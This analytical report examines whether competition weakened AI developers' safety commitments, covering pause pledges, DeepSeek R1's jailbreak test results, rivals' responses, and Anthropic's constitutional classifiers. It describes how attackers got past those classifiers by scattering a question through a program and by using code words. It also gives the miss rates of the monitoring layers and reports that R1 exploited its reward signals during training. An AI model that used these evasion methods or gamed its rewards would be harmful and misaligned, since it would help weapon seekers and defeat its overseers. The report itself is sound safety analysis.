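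The grades are weak evidence about pause commitments because a framework grade also covers how a company identifies, analyses and manages risk. Anthropic had the best framework grade a few months after giving up its unilateral promise to pause, and its overall grade was the same as in the previous edition. Comparisons with earlier editions are also imperfect because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

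The panel is not neutral, either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four companies did not answer the survey, so their grades depend more on what they choose to publish. One of them, Mistral, objected that the method penalises developers whose models anyone can download and adapt.

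These limits matter less for the finding on pause pledges, because readers can check much of it against the frameworks. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, which explained its decision at length. OpenAI added an exception but retained its promise to halt development at the Critical level. Meta's case is harder to assess from the 2025 texts because its first framework already measured danger relative to other models.

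By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies had said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended, and none had promised to stop first.

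## Did DeepSeek R1 make rivals lower their safeguards?

Developers write competitor clauses for cases in which a rival releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. On January 20, 2025, three months after Anthropic widened its clause, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to that description.

R1 is a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek trained it. The company started with the base version of V3, a general model from 2024, and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average, most strongly when few succeeded. The reward at this stage covered only correctness and format. DeepSeek later added rewards for helpful and harmless answers, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 training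 steps, because the model tended to exploit such rewards if training went on longer.

R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for o1, though it was worse at science questions and much worse at recalling facts. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, o1 cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $60 per million of output, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and sell them.

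The training seemed cheap too. Cisco, the network-equipment company, cited a reported cost of about $6 million. DeepSeek later said that turning its V3 model into R1 cost $294,000, not counting V3 itself or earlier trial runs. Share prices fell because R1 appeared to undermine the belief that better AI needs ever more computing power, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's store.

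R1's release is a useful test of how competition affects safeguards. Rivals did not choose its date, and some had already announced their plans, so we can compare those plans with what they did. Slower causes, such as cheaper testing methods, are unlikely to produce a sudden change within the same few weeks.

### How weak were R1's safeguards?

Testers soon found that R1 was easy to jailbreak, meaning a cleverly worded request could get past its training to refuse. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 randomly chosen requests from the 400 harmful ones in HarmBench. DeepSeek later ran its own tests of R1. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published results for R1 and a May version in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

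| Tester | Method | Harmful answers from R1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 50 requests, automated jailbreaks | 100% | o1-preview 26%, others 36–96% |
| DeepSeek | 1,120 questions, no jailbreak | 25% (8.5% with DeepSeek's filter) | o1 9%, GPT-4o 22% |
| DeepSeek | Same questions with jailbreaks | 86% (4% with the filter) | o1 12%, GPT-4o 30% |
| CAISI | Malicious requests, common jailbreak | 94% (May version) | American models 8% |

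Cisco's 100 per cent result is less damning than it looks, because the worst of the other models resisted only two more of the 50 requests than R1 did, according to SecurityWeek. R1 was clearly weaker than o1-preview, but not clearly weaker than every other model on the market. Cisco also sells protection for AI systems. It suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had damaged R1's safety, but its test couldn't show this because it compared finished models rather than training methods.

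There is better evidence that something went wrong in training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found signs that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. By DeepSeek's own figures, without a filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36 per cent of the jailbreak questions and R1 to 86 per cent. The two models share a base, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards, but we can't tell whether the reasoning training made R1 less safe or the safety training was too light.

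The academic study also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on small models from Google and Meta. One developer's weak safeguards can therefore make other companies' models more dangerous even if those companies change nothing.

DeepSeek's filter first compares each conversation with a list of keywords. It sends any matches to V3, along with 11 safety rules, and withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation. In DeepSeek's test, the filter stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but refused 87 per cent of the requests. It is part of DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without it. DeepSeek can only advise businesses that run R1 to build something similar.

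The same problem complicates CAISI's comparison. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models. It couldn't have downloaded GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are private, so part of the gap may come from comparing bare models with services that have filters. But the fourth American model, gpt-oss, is downloadable. If it was among those that complied with only 5 to 12 per cent of the requests, open weights alone don't explain R1's weakness.

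CAISI's announcement was also openly political, quoting the commerce secretary as saying that American AI "dominates". CAISI called its results preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Still, its figure of 94 per cent is not far from the 86 per cent that DeepSeek, with no reason to exaggerate, measured on its own model.

DeepSeek has disclosed more since the release. Its safety report uses scores DeepSeek collected in April 2025, so the company finished it at least two months after the public could download R1. In the report, Guo and colleagues concede that a jailbroken R1 could give workable plans for making explosives and that further training can remove a public model's protections. They rate the bare model's safety as moderate.

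It is harder to say whether DeepSeek has improved its safeguards. The May 2025 version of R1 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models that CAISI tested, and it still failed almost every time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers a much newer model, but only its abilities and price. Other Chinese developers may have made progress. NIST found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested, but warned that people who run such models themselves can still get around the safeguards.

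### What rivals did by the end of April

The table lists the main responses from four American rivals, along with policy changes that came in the same months.

| Date (2025) | Developer | What it said or did | Planned before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | OpenAI | Promised to bring some releases forward | No, but only a statement of intent |
| January 29 | Anthropic | Chief executive called for tighter controls on chip exports to China | He had made the same case on January 6 |
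| January 31 | OpenAI | Released o3-mini | Yes, for about this date |
| February 3 | Meta | Published its first safety framework | Yes, promised in May 2024 |
| February 4 | Google DeepMind | Revised its safety framework | Unclear |
| February 5 | Google | Gave free users a model that shows its reasoning | Test version out since December 2024 |
| February 6 | OpenAI | Showed users more of o3-mini's reasoning | No known plan |
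| February 24 | Anthropic | Released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows its reasoning, at its predecessor's price | Unclear |
| March 13 | OpenAI, Google | Advised the White House on AI policy, including export controls | The government had asked for advice |
| April 5 | Meta | Released Llama 4 | Yes, for early 2025 |
| April 15 | OpenAI | Added a competitor clause to its framework | Unclear |
| April 16 | OpenAI | Released o3 | Yes, for soon after o3-mini |

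OpenAI's Sam Altman made the clearest promise to speed up. In The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, he calls R1 "an impressive model" and says "we will pull up some releases." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI moved up the release of o3-mini.

If R1 made OpenAI release o3-mini sooner, it was probably not by much. Quartz had reported in December that OpenAI planned to launch the model around the end of January, and it came out on January 31. OpenAI may have privately delayed the launch after that report, and R1 could then have led it to return to the original date. The full o3 was due "shortly after" o3-mini but took another 11 weeks, so there is no sign that R1 sped up its release.

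The changes to price and access are easier to see. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, 63 per cent less than for o1-mini, the model it replaced, but still about twice R1's price. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches o3-mini, a Cost-Efficient Reasoning Model Rivaling DeepSeek* (2025) reports that o3-mini was also OpenAI's first reasoning model for free users, and that some paying customers could now send it 150 messages a day instead of 50. However, OpenAI had previewed the model in December (OpenAI, 2025), and SiliconANGLE reports that it was meant to be a lower-cost version of o3 from the start. R1 may therefore have affected how low the price went, but OpenAI was already planning a cheaper model.

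Meta gives its weights away, so it had little to cut. But R1, as another free model, threatened Meta directly, and Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) names Meta among the companies that R1 alarmed.

The companies mostly argued for export control policies they already wanted. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had favoured tighter controls before R1. OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed America's lead was narrowing, and supported keeping advanced chips from China while easing sales to allies. Google warned that the existing rules overburdened American cloud companies. If the controls had worked as Amodei hoped, they would have reduced the pressure from Chinese rivals without any developer changing its own safeguards.

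### Why OpenAI showed more of the model's reasoning

R1 shows all the reasoning it writes before an answer. OpenAI had shown only a high-level outline, and TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that it was hiding the rest from rivals. On February 6, OpenAI started showing a fuller version. This is probably the most direct response to R1, since Jackson's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (2025) links the change to R1 and OpenAI had not announced plans for it.

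The company mainly gave up some commercial secrecy, but the change could also have affected safety. When DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench without its filter, it rated 58 per cent of responses safe based on the final answer alone, but only 35 per cent when it also judged the visible reasoning. So R1 sometimes wrote out harmful material in its reasoning before refusing a request.

Guo and colleagues tried to deal with this by rewarding R1 for harmless reasoning as well as harmless answers, though such training can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

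Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI did not show users its model's raw reasoning. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reproduces a post in which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the new display, "These aren't the raw CoTs" (chains of thought). Users saw an edited version, so OpenAI could leave out harmful passages without training the model to avoid writing them.

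### Did anyone copy R1's weak safeguards?

OpenAI does not seem to have lowered its safeguards for o3-mini. It had invited outside safety researchers to test the model in December, and the system card was available by launch day, when Willison, a programmer and blogger, discussed it. McKay reports in *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI* that the model did better than GPT-4o on safety and jailbreak tests.

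*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as a beta version of o3-mini. OpenAI's filter had rejected 44.8 per cent of the test inputs, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers did not know whether the public version would keep that filter, so their result is better evidence of how safe OpenAI could make o3-mini than of how safe the released version was.

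But o3-mini is a poor test of whether R1 shortened safety testing. OpenAI released it 11 days after R1, so much of its testing must have been finished before R1 came out. Later models would be a better test. In April there were complaints that o3's testing was hurried, but the big fall in testing time came before R1, so they are weak evidence that R1 was to blame. Google's late system card for its March model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may be another case of erosion, but it is hard to connect to R1 in particular.

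The changes to safety frameworks fit the timing of R1's release better. Google DeepMind published its sentence about depending on other developers' protocols 15 days after R1, and OpenAI published its competitor clause 12 weeks after. Google probably didn't draft and approve a new framework in two weeks, and the AI summit about to begin in Paris gave it a reason to publish then. OpenAI had enough time to react to R1. The release would have made a careless rival much easier to imagine, though Anthropic had already imagined one in 2024. Neither revision lowered any protection on a model at the time.

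Rivals appear to have responded to R1 mostly with lower prices, wider access and more visible reasoning, and perhaps by hurrying one release by a few days. This is roughly what the keep-or-cut condition predicts for a filter OpenAI had already built, since removing it would not have got o3-mini out any sooner. It is little evidence about safeguards that cause delay.

Even this modest conclusion assumes that R1 was the main thing that changed, and it wasn't. Donald Trump took office the day DeepSeek released R1, and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours. A developer that relaxed its policy that spring may have been responding to the new administration, to DeepSeek or to both. All four companies faced both events, so we have no similar company that faced only one to compare them with. We also can't see plans that developers dropped. If a developer had planned to add a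 month of testing in 2025 but decided against it because of R1, its record would look the same as if it had never considered the idea.

R1 may also have weakened safeguards so gradually that the change didn't show by April. Suppose a misuse classifier adds $0.10 to the cost of producing a million tokens. That is 0.2 per cent of o1's output price, but 2.3 per cent of o3-mini's and 4.6 per cent of R1's. A manager who would hardly notice 0.2 per cent might well ask for a cheaper classifier at 4.6 per cent. Classifiers may get cheaper too, especially if they use small models, but a developer that has to match R1's price has less money to spend on checking each answer.

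## Did safeguards against catastrophic misuse hold?

Within months of R1's release, the leading American developers were doing more to check answers about biological weapons, even though they now had to compete with DeepSeek's prices. This is hard to explain if competition erodes safeguards, because these protections mostly benefit people other than the developers and their customers.

### New protections in 2025

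Anthropic acted first. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The tier is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, the company measured that help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023. This baseline is fixed, so a model doesn't start to look safer because a rival has released something worse. (The competitor clause in the same document could still have let Anthropic lower the protections.)

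Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It reports in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 unless the company could determine that a model was far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had been preparing since its previous launch so that it could improve the protections before it needed them. Anthropic might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model.

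In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety had tried to extract dangerous information from it and found that it could pull together published research on creating and modifying biological threats, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose the classification as a precaution, according to its *ChatGPT agent system card*. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same precaution for the reasoning version of the company's next flagship model.

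That summer, Google DeepMind also added protections to its reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after tests set off the company's early warning for help with such weapons.

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to allow more safety tests, then released it in August for anyone to download. Because OpenAI can't screen conversations on other people's computers, it had trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even this copy fell short of its High threshold. In April, insiders had accused OpenAI of neglecting this kind of fine-tuning test on its newer models.

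### How the layers work together

Anthropic builds its misuse classifiers from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with, which it calls a constitution. The list might permit chemistry homework but forbid help with making a nerve agent. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and trains a second language model to tell them apart. When a customer uses Claude, this second model checks the request and then the answer as Claude writes it, and can stop the answer partway through. At launch, the ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons.

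Other layers deal with what the classifiers miss:

- Slower monitors examine conversations afterwards. They can use more computing power because nobody is waiting for a reply, but they can't stop an answer in time.
- Outside hackers receive rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for others.
- When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has an AI model write many variations on it and retrains a classifier to block them, which it aims to do within days or weeks.
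- Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some biology laboratories, can apply for exemptions. Anthropic checks that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed its rules before. It continues to monitor them and can turn the classifiers back on.

OpenAI built similar layers for ChatGPT agent. A fast classifier scans all traffic for biology, and a slower monitor looks for content about making weapons. VentureBeat reports that the classifier catches 96 per cent of its targets and the monitor 84 per cent. If the monitor's figure applies to conversations the classifier has flagged, together they miss about 19 per cent of dangerous requests.

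This is better than it sounds because, according to Anthropic's advisers, building such a weapon is a long process in which a user would need help repeatedly. If each request had an independent 19 per cent chance of getting through, a user who needed five answers in a row would succeed less than once in 3,000 tries. But the chances aren't independent if the user has a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any question. Anthropic therefore concentrates on making universal jailbreaks rare, and doesn't try to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

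### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic admits in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an early prototype of its classifiers refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. The research paper of the same name (2025) describes an improved version that increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a figure based on only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

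Attackers then found two ways around the classifiers. They could scatter the pieces of a question through a computer program and ask the model to reassemble them. Or they could have the model use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, so that a classifier reading only the answer would not flag it. Such attacks also make the model less useful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two of them cut Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. The researchers worried about the gap between the two scores, because somebody may find another attack that degrades the answers less.

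The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This made coded answers easier to spot but took 50 per cent more computing power. They then added a less demanding classifier to screen the traffic first, so that the combined one read only about a tenth of it. This screening classifier can raise many false alarms, because suspicious conversations get a second check instead of a refusal.

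Finally, they replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute and sends 5.5 per cent of traffic on to the high-compute classifier.

| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real conversations refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
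| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A "serious" jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed. That fits the table, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would have paid an extra $237 million a year for the first published version and would pay about $10 million for the final one.

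Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Most of that improvement seems to have come before the new design, because the oldest version in the table already refused only 0.073 per cent. The final version refuses slightly more than the two before it.

The evidence that protection improved is weaker. Even if the final version were no better than the oldest, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

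Still, these tests provide no evidence that Anthropic saved money by accepting weaker protection. The keep-or-cut condition implied that a developer under pressure would switch to a cheaper classifier or block fewer topics. Anthropic switched to a cheaper classifier, but it also extended the classifiers from Opus to its mid-sized model, Sonnet 4.5.

### Hacking abilities in 2026

Requests about hacking are harder to filter than requests about biological weapons, because a security engineer looking for a flaw may type the same thing as an attacker. A classifier strict enough to stop the attacker would also refuse many legitimate customers. Developers can instead restrict who can use the model, but this delays sales to everyone else, so competition will probably make such limits hard to maintain.

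Safeguards against catastrophic misuse were not obviously fragile in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for under $50 a run. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers judged systems of this kind too consequential to release without robust restrictions. In June, the public got Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards.

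Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Developers also still applied their own thresholds to hacking, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

These limits may cost developers less than they seem to. A developer can still sell a restricted model to large companies, which pay well to find their own flaws before somebody else does. But everyone else had to wait, and the developers accepted that delay while rivals were releasing strong models every few weeks.

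### What developers dropped or never built

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in April 2025. Its first safety framework had listed persuasion alongside biological weapons, hacking and AI autonomy, because a very persuasive model could, for example, help someone manipulate an election. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for users, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse.

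OpenAI's old framework barred it from releasing any model that still scored "high" in a tracked category after it had added protections. In January 2025, it rated o3-mini "medium" on persuasion, one level below "high." Dropping persuasion from the framework therefore removed a possible obstacle to later releases, much as other developers revised their pause commitments when their models approached a threshold. OpenAI may also have had a good reason, since it is harder to explain how persuasion would cause mass deaths than how a virus would. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its own framework, so competition didn't force the change on everyone.

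Just before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it widened the exception for insiders in its security rules. The rules had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded any "sophisticated insider", which means anyone who has standing access to systems that process the model's weights or can ask for temporary access. The policy gives no number, so this could be a small team or much of the technical staff.

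Anthropic argued that theft by staff mattered little here because the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That is only partly convincing, because those people could get the model if it were stolen and ended up on the internet. Outside criminals may also break in by taking over an employee's account. But Anthropic had introduced a rule requiring a second person's approval for any access to the weights, which makes a single stolen account less useful. The timing suggests that Anthropic might not have met the requirement under its old wording, but doesn't prove it.

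The company also narrowly met its expectation that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would need to work on security. It reported 5.2 per cent, including "security-adjacent" roles.

Anthropic also abandoned a 2023 promise to define the next tier, ASL-4, before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called the 2023 policy "outdated". In a March 2025 changelog, Anthropic argued more fully that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so defining each level in advance would add needless complexity. This may be right, but the old promise would have required Anthropic to say what it would do about a stronger model before it had one to sell.

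OpenAI described ChatGPT agent's classifiers in detail but said less about protecting the model from theft. Its framework requires stronger security for a High model, but the online commentary *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had put those controls in place. The commentary adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

Some developers had few safeguards to weaken. By mid-2026, DeepSeek and Mistral still had not published a safety framework. xAI had one, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Meta did better. Its framework was more detailed than before, and it offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks.

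### Why the main protections survived

Anthropic turned on its classifiers in May 2025, when it described the extra computing they needed as "moderate". It didn't publish the version that needs 1 per cent more computing until the following January, so that reduction can't explain why it adopted them. The low computing requirement better explains why Anthropic kept the classifiers in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause. But the requirement fell partly because the company paid researchers to reduce it, which it would hardly have done if it had been looking for an excuse to drop the classifiers.

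Thresholds written in advance explain the timing better. Anthropic says it developed the classifiers to comply with its own policy, and the dates support this. In October 2024, three months before R1 and seven months before Opus 4, Anthropic published a plan for classifiers, slower monitors, exemptions for trusted users and a rapid response to jailbreaks. The system it launched closely followed this plan. A developer that starts early enough can add a protection without delaying the model. Without the threshold, Anthropic might have started only when the model was nearly finished, and would then have had to choose between the classifiers and the launch date.

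But OpenAI had also written down its persuasion threshold, and Anthropic its rule about insiders. A threshold gets a safeguard built on time, but whether the developer keeps that safeguard depends on something else.

The best evidence about why some safeguards hold and others weaken comes from comparing two at Anthropic. In the same month, the company introduced classifiers on customers' conversations and narrowed its protection against insiders. Both safeguards were part of ASL-3 and addressed the same danger, and the same leaders decided on both under the same government. The obvious difference is that guarding against trusted employees slows down the researchers who work with the weights every day, while the classifiers don't. This is only one case, and Anthropic's own explanation, that insiders mattered less to this danger, would also account for the two decisions.

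Inexpensive classifiers and government attention don't easily explain why xAI did less than Anthropic and OpenAI, since Anthropic has published its methods and all three companies operate under the same federal government. Conviction among staff and leaders is a more plausible explanation. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. At OpenAI, by contrast, Boaz Barak publicly defended the High classification against people who think that models only repeat what a search engine would find, according to the blog post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. Companies may also differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on cautious business customers.

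It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was cautious out of conviction or out of concern for its reputation. Its caution won some approval, for example from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, whose *Risky Business* called the classification a "significant step". But it also produced headlines such as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). A company that cared only about its image might have kept quiet, since it had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold. A cynic would answer that such a warning also advertises how capable the model is.

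Fear of a traceable disaster would help explain why OpenAI kept its biological protections and dropped persuasion. After a virus attack, investigators could find the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, and the developer might not survive the scandal. Nobody could trace a lost election to one chatbot with the same confidence. However, governments also worry more about biological weapons than about persuasive chatbots, and their attention could also explain OpenAI's choice. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a danger that investigators could easily trace but governments ignored.

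Official pressure is a poor explanation for American developers' protections in 2025. The political climate was anti-regulatory, developers had little reason to fear their own government, and Semafor quoted a warning that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Pressure became a much better explanation in June 2026, when the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market within days. If a developer has restricted its models' hacking abilities since then, outsiders could not tell from its conduct whether it was following its own judgement or trying to avoid the next order.

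## Does long-term alignment research lose out to product safety work?

Long-term alignment research came third in the ranking, even though it doesn't delay releases. Developers have less reason to protect it than to keep a chatbot's filter, because investigators may be able to trace an attack to the chatbot but can't trace a future accident to a study that nobody carried out.

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to distinguish "immediate product safety", such as preventing jailbreaks, from forward-looking research. Forward-looking research includes work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study how the misbehaviour arises. A developer can sell the results of product safety work this year, whereas forward-looking research may only matter for a model that nobody has built yet.

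### Research that serves both purposes

Many projects are both long-term alignment research and product safety work, and learning from human feedback is the best example. People compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), this was one of the three main parts of OpenAI's early alignment research, along with training AI to help people evaluate answers and training AI to do alignment research itself. BTW Media's *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, also worked on ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT.

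| Research | What customers want now | What more capable systems would need |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | A chatbot that follows instructions | A way to judge work too complicated for people to check |
| Fewer false statements | Reliable answers about law or medicine | A model that reports what it knows even when hiding it would help it reach a goal |
| Resistance to hostile instructions | An agent that can read email without obeying orders hidden in it | An agent that other, cleverer agents can't recruit |
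| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) | Easier debugging and cheaper misuse classifiers | Detection of plans that the model never writes down |

Any developer with customers has a reason to pay for the work in the middle column. For instance, Anthropic's cheapest classifier uses a probe that reads the main model's internal calculations. Nobody is yet buying the work in the right-hand column. A developer could stop that work, double its spending on the middle column, and truthfully say it was spending more on alignment.

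Trout gives two further reasons why developers provide too little safety research: it has large upfront costs, and much of the benefit goes to other companies. As an invented example, suppose a research programme costs $50 million and its published findings would be worth $30 million to each of five developers. The five would gain $150 million in total, but a developer that paid for the programme alone would lose $20 million. A single company with all five developers' customers might gain the whole $150 million, so it would have reason to fund the programme. Competition divides the benefit among more companies, and can therefore leave even research that delays nothing without funding.

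### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and to solve the main technical problems within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead the team, while other staff would continue working on the safety of current products.

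The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was for a fixed amount of computing power, to be used over four years. If the team had received a quarter of that amount each year while OpenAI's total supply doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to about six unnamed people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter and gave the team far less. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, a stand-in for people controlling an AI system smarter than they are.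 One source said the shortage of chips prevented more ambitious work.

The same source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. On the last reading, the most generous to OpenAI, the team was on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it after ten months. OpenAI might also have counted other teams' work, since it had said it expected many of them to contribute. There is no sign that OpenAI made either argument, and it did not respond to Kahn.

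Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was moving them to other teams. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, described this as folding Superalignment into the company's broader research.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn took their statement to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. This approach is scientifically respectable, since researchers may learn little about systems they can't examine, but it is also the one that interferes least with a company's product launches.

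It is harder to show that competition caused the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Altman and the staff forced the board to reverse its decision. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. On this account, office politics explains the timing better than anything a rival did. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, in which case OpenAI never really kept its promise.

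Competition could still explain why chips were so scarce. A chip that runs alignment experiments can't also train the next model or serve customers, and those uses are worth more when rivals are close. The direct cost of a safeguard in the keep-or-cut condition therefore rises with competition, even if the safeguard delays nothing. But none of Kahn's sources linked a rejected request to a particular rival or launch.

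OpenAI's promise had failed by May 2024, five months before Anthropic widened the exception to its pause commitment and four months before METR got only six days with o1-preview. Alignment research ranked behind those two safeguards only because delay counts double, so this case suggests that delay should count for less. But one company's broken promise is weak evidence, and insiders also accused OpenAI of rushing its tests of GPT-4o the same month.

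Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The provision could have kept people quiet even if it was never enforced, so we can't assume that former staff who said nothing were content. We also can't assume that those who did speak were typical.

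### What happened to OpenAI's later safety teams?

More researchers left over the following months, and Fortune (2024) names eight of them, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team in 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. She said the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined but had become more like a product-focused organisation, NeuronFeed reports. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but we can't infer from the verdict why the company closed the team.

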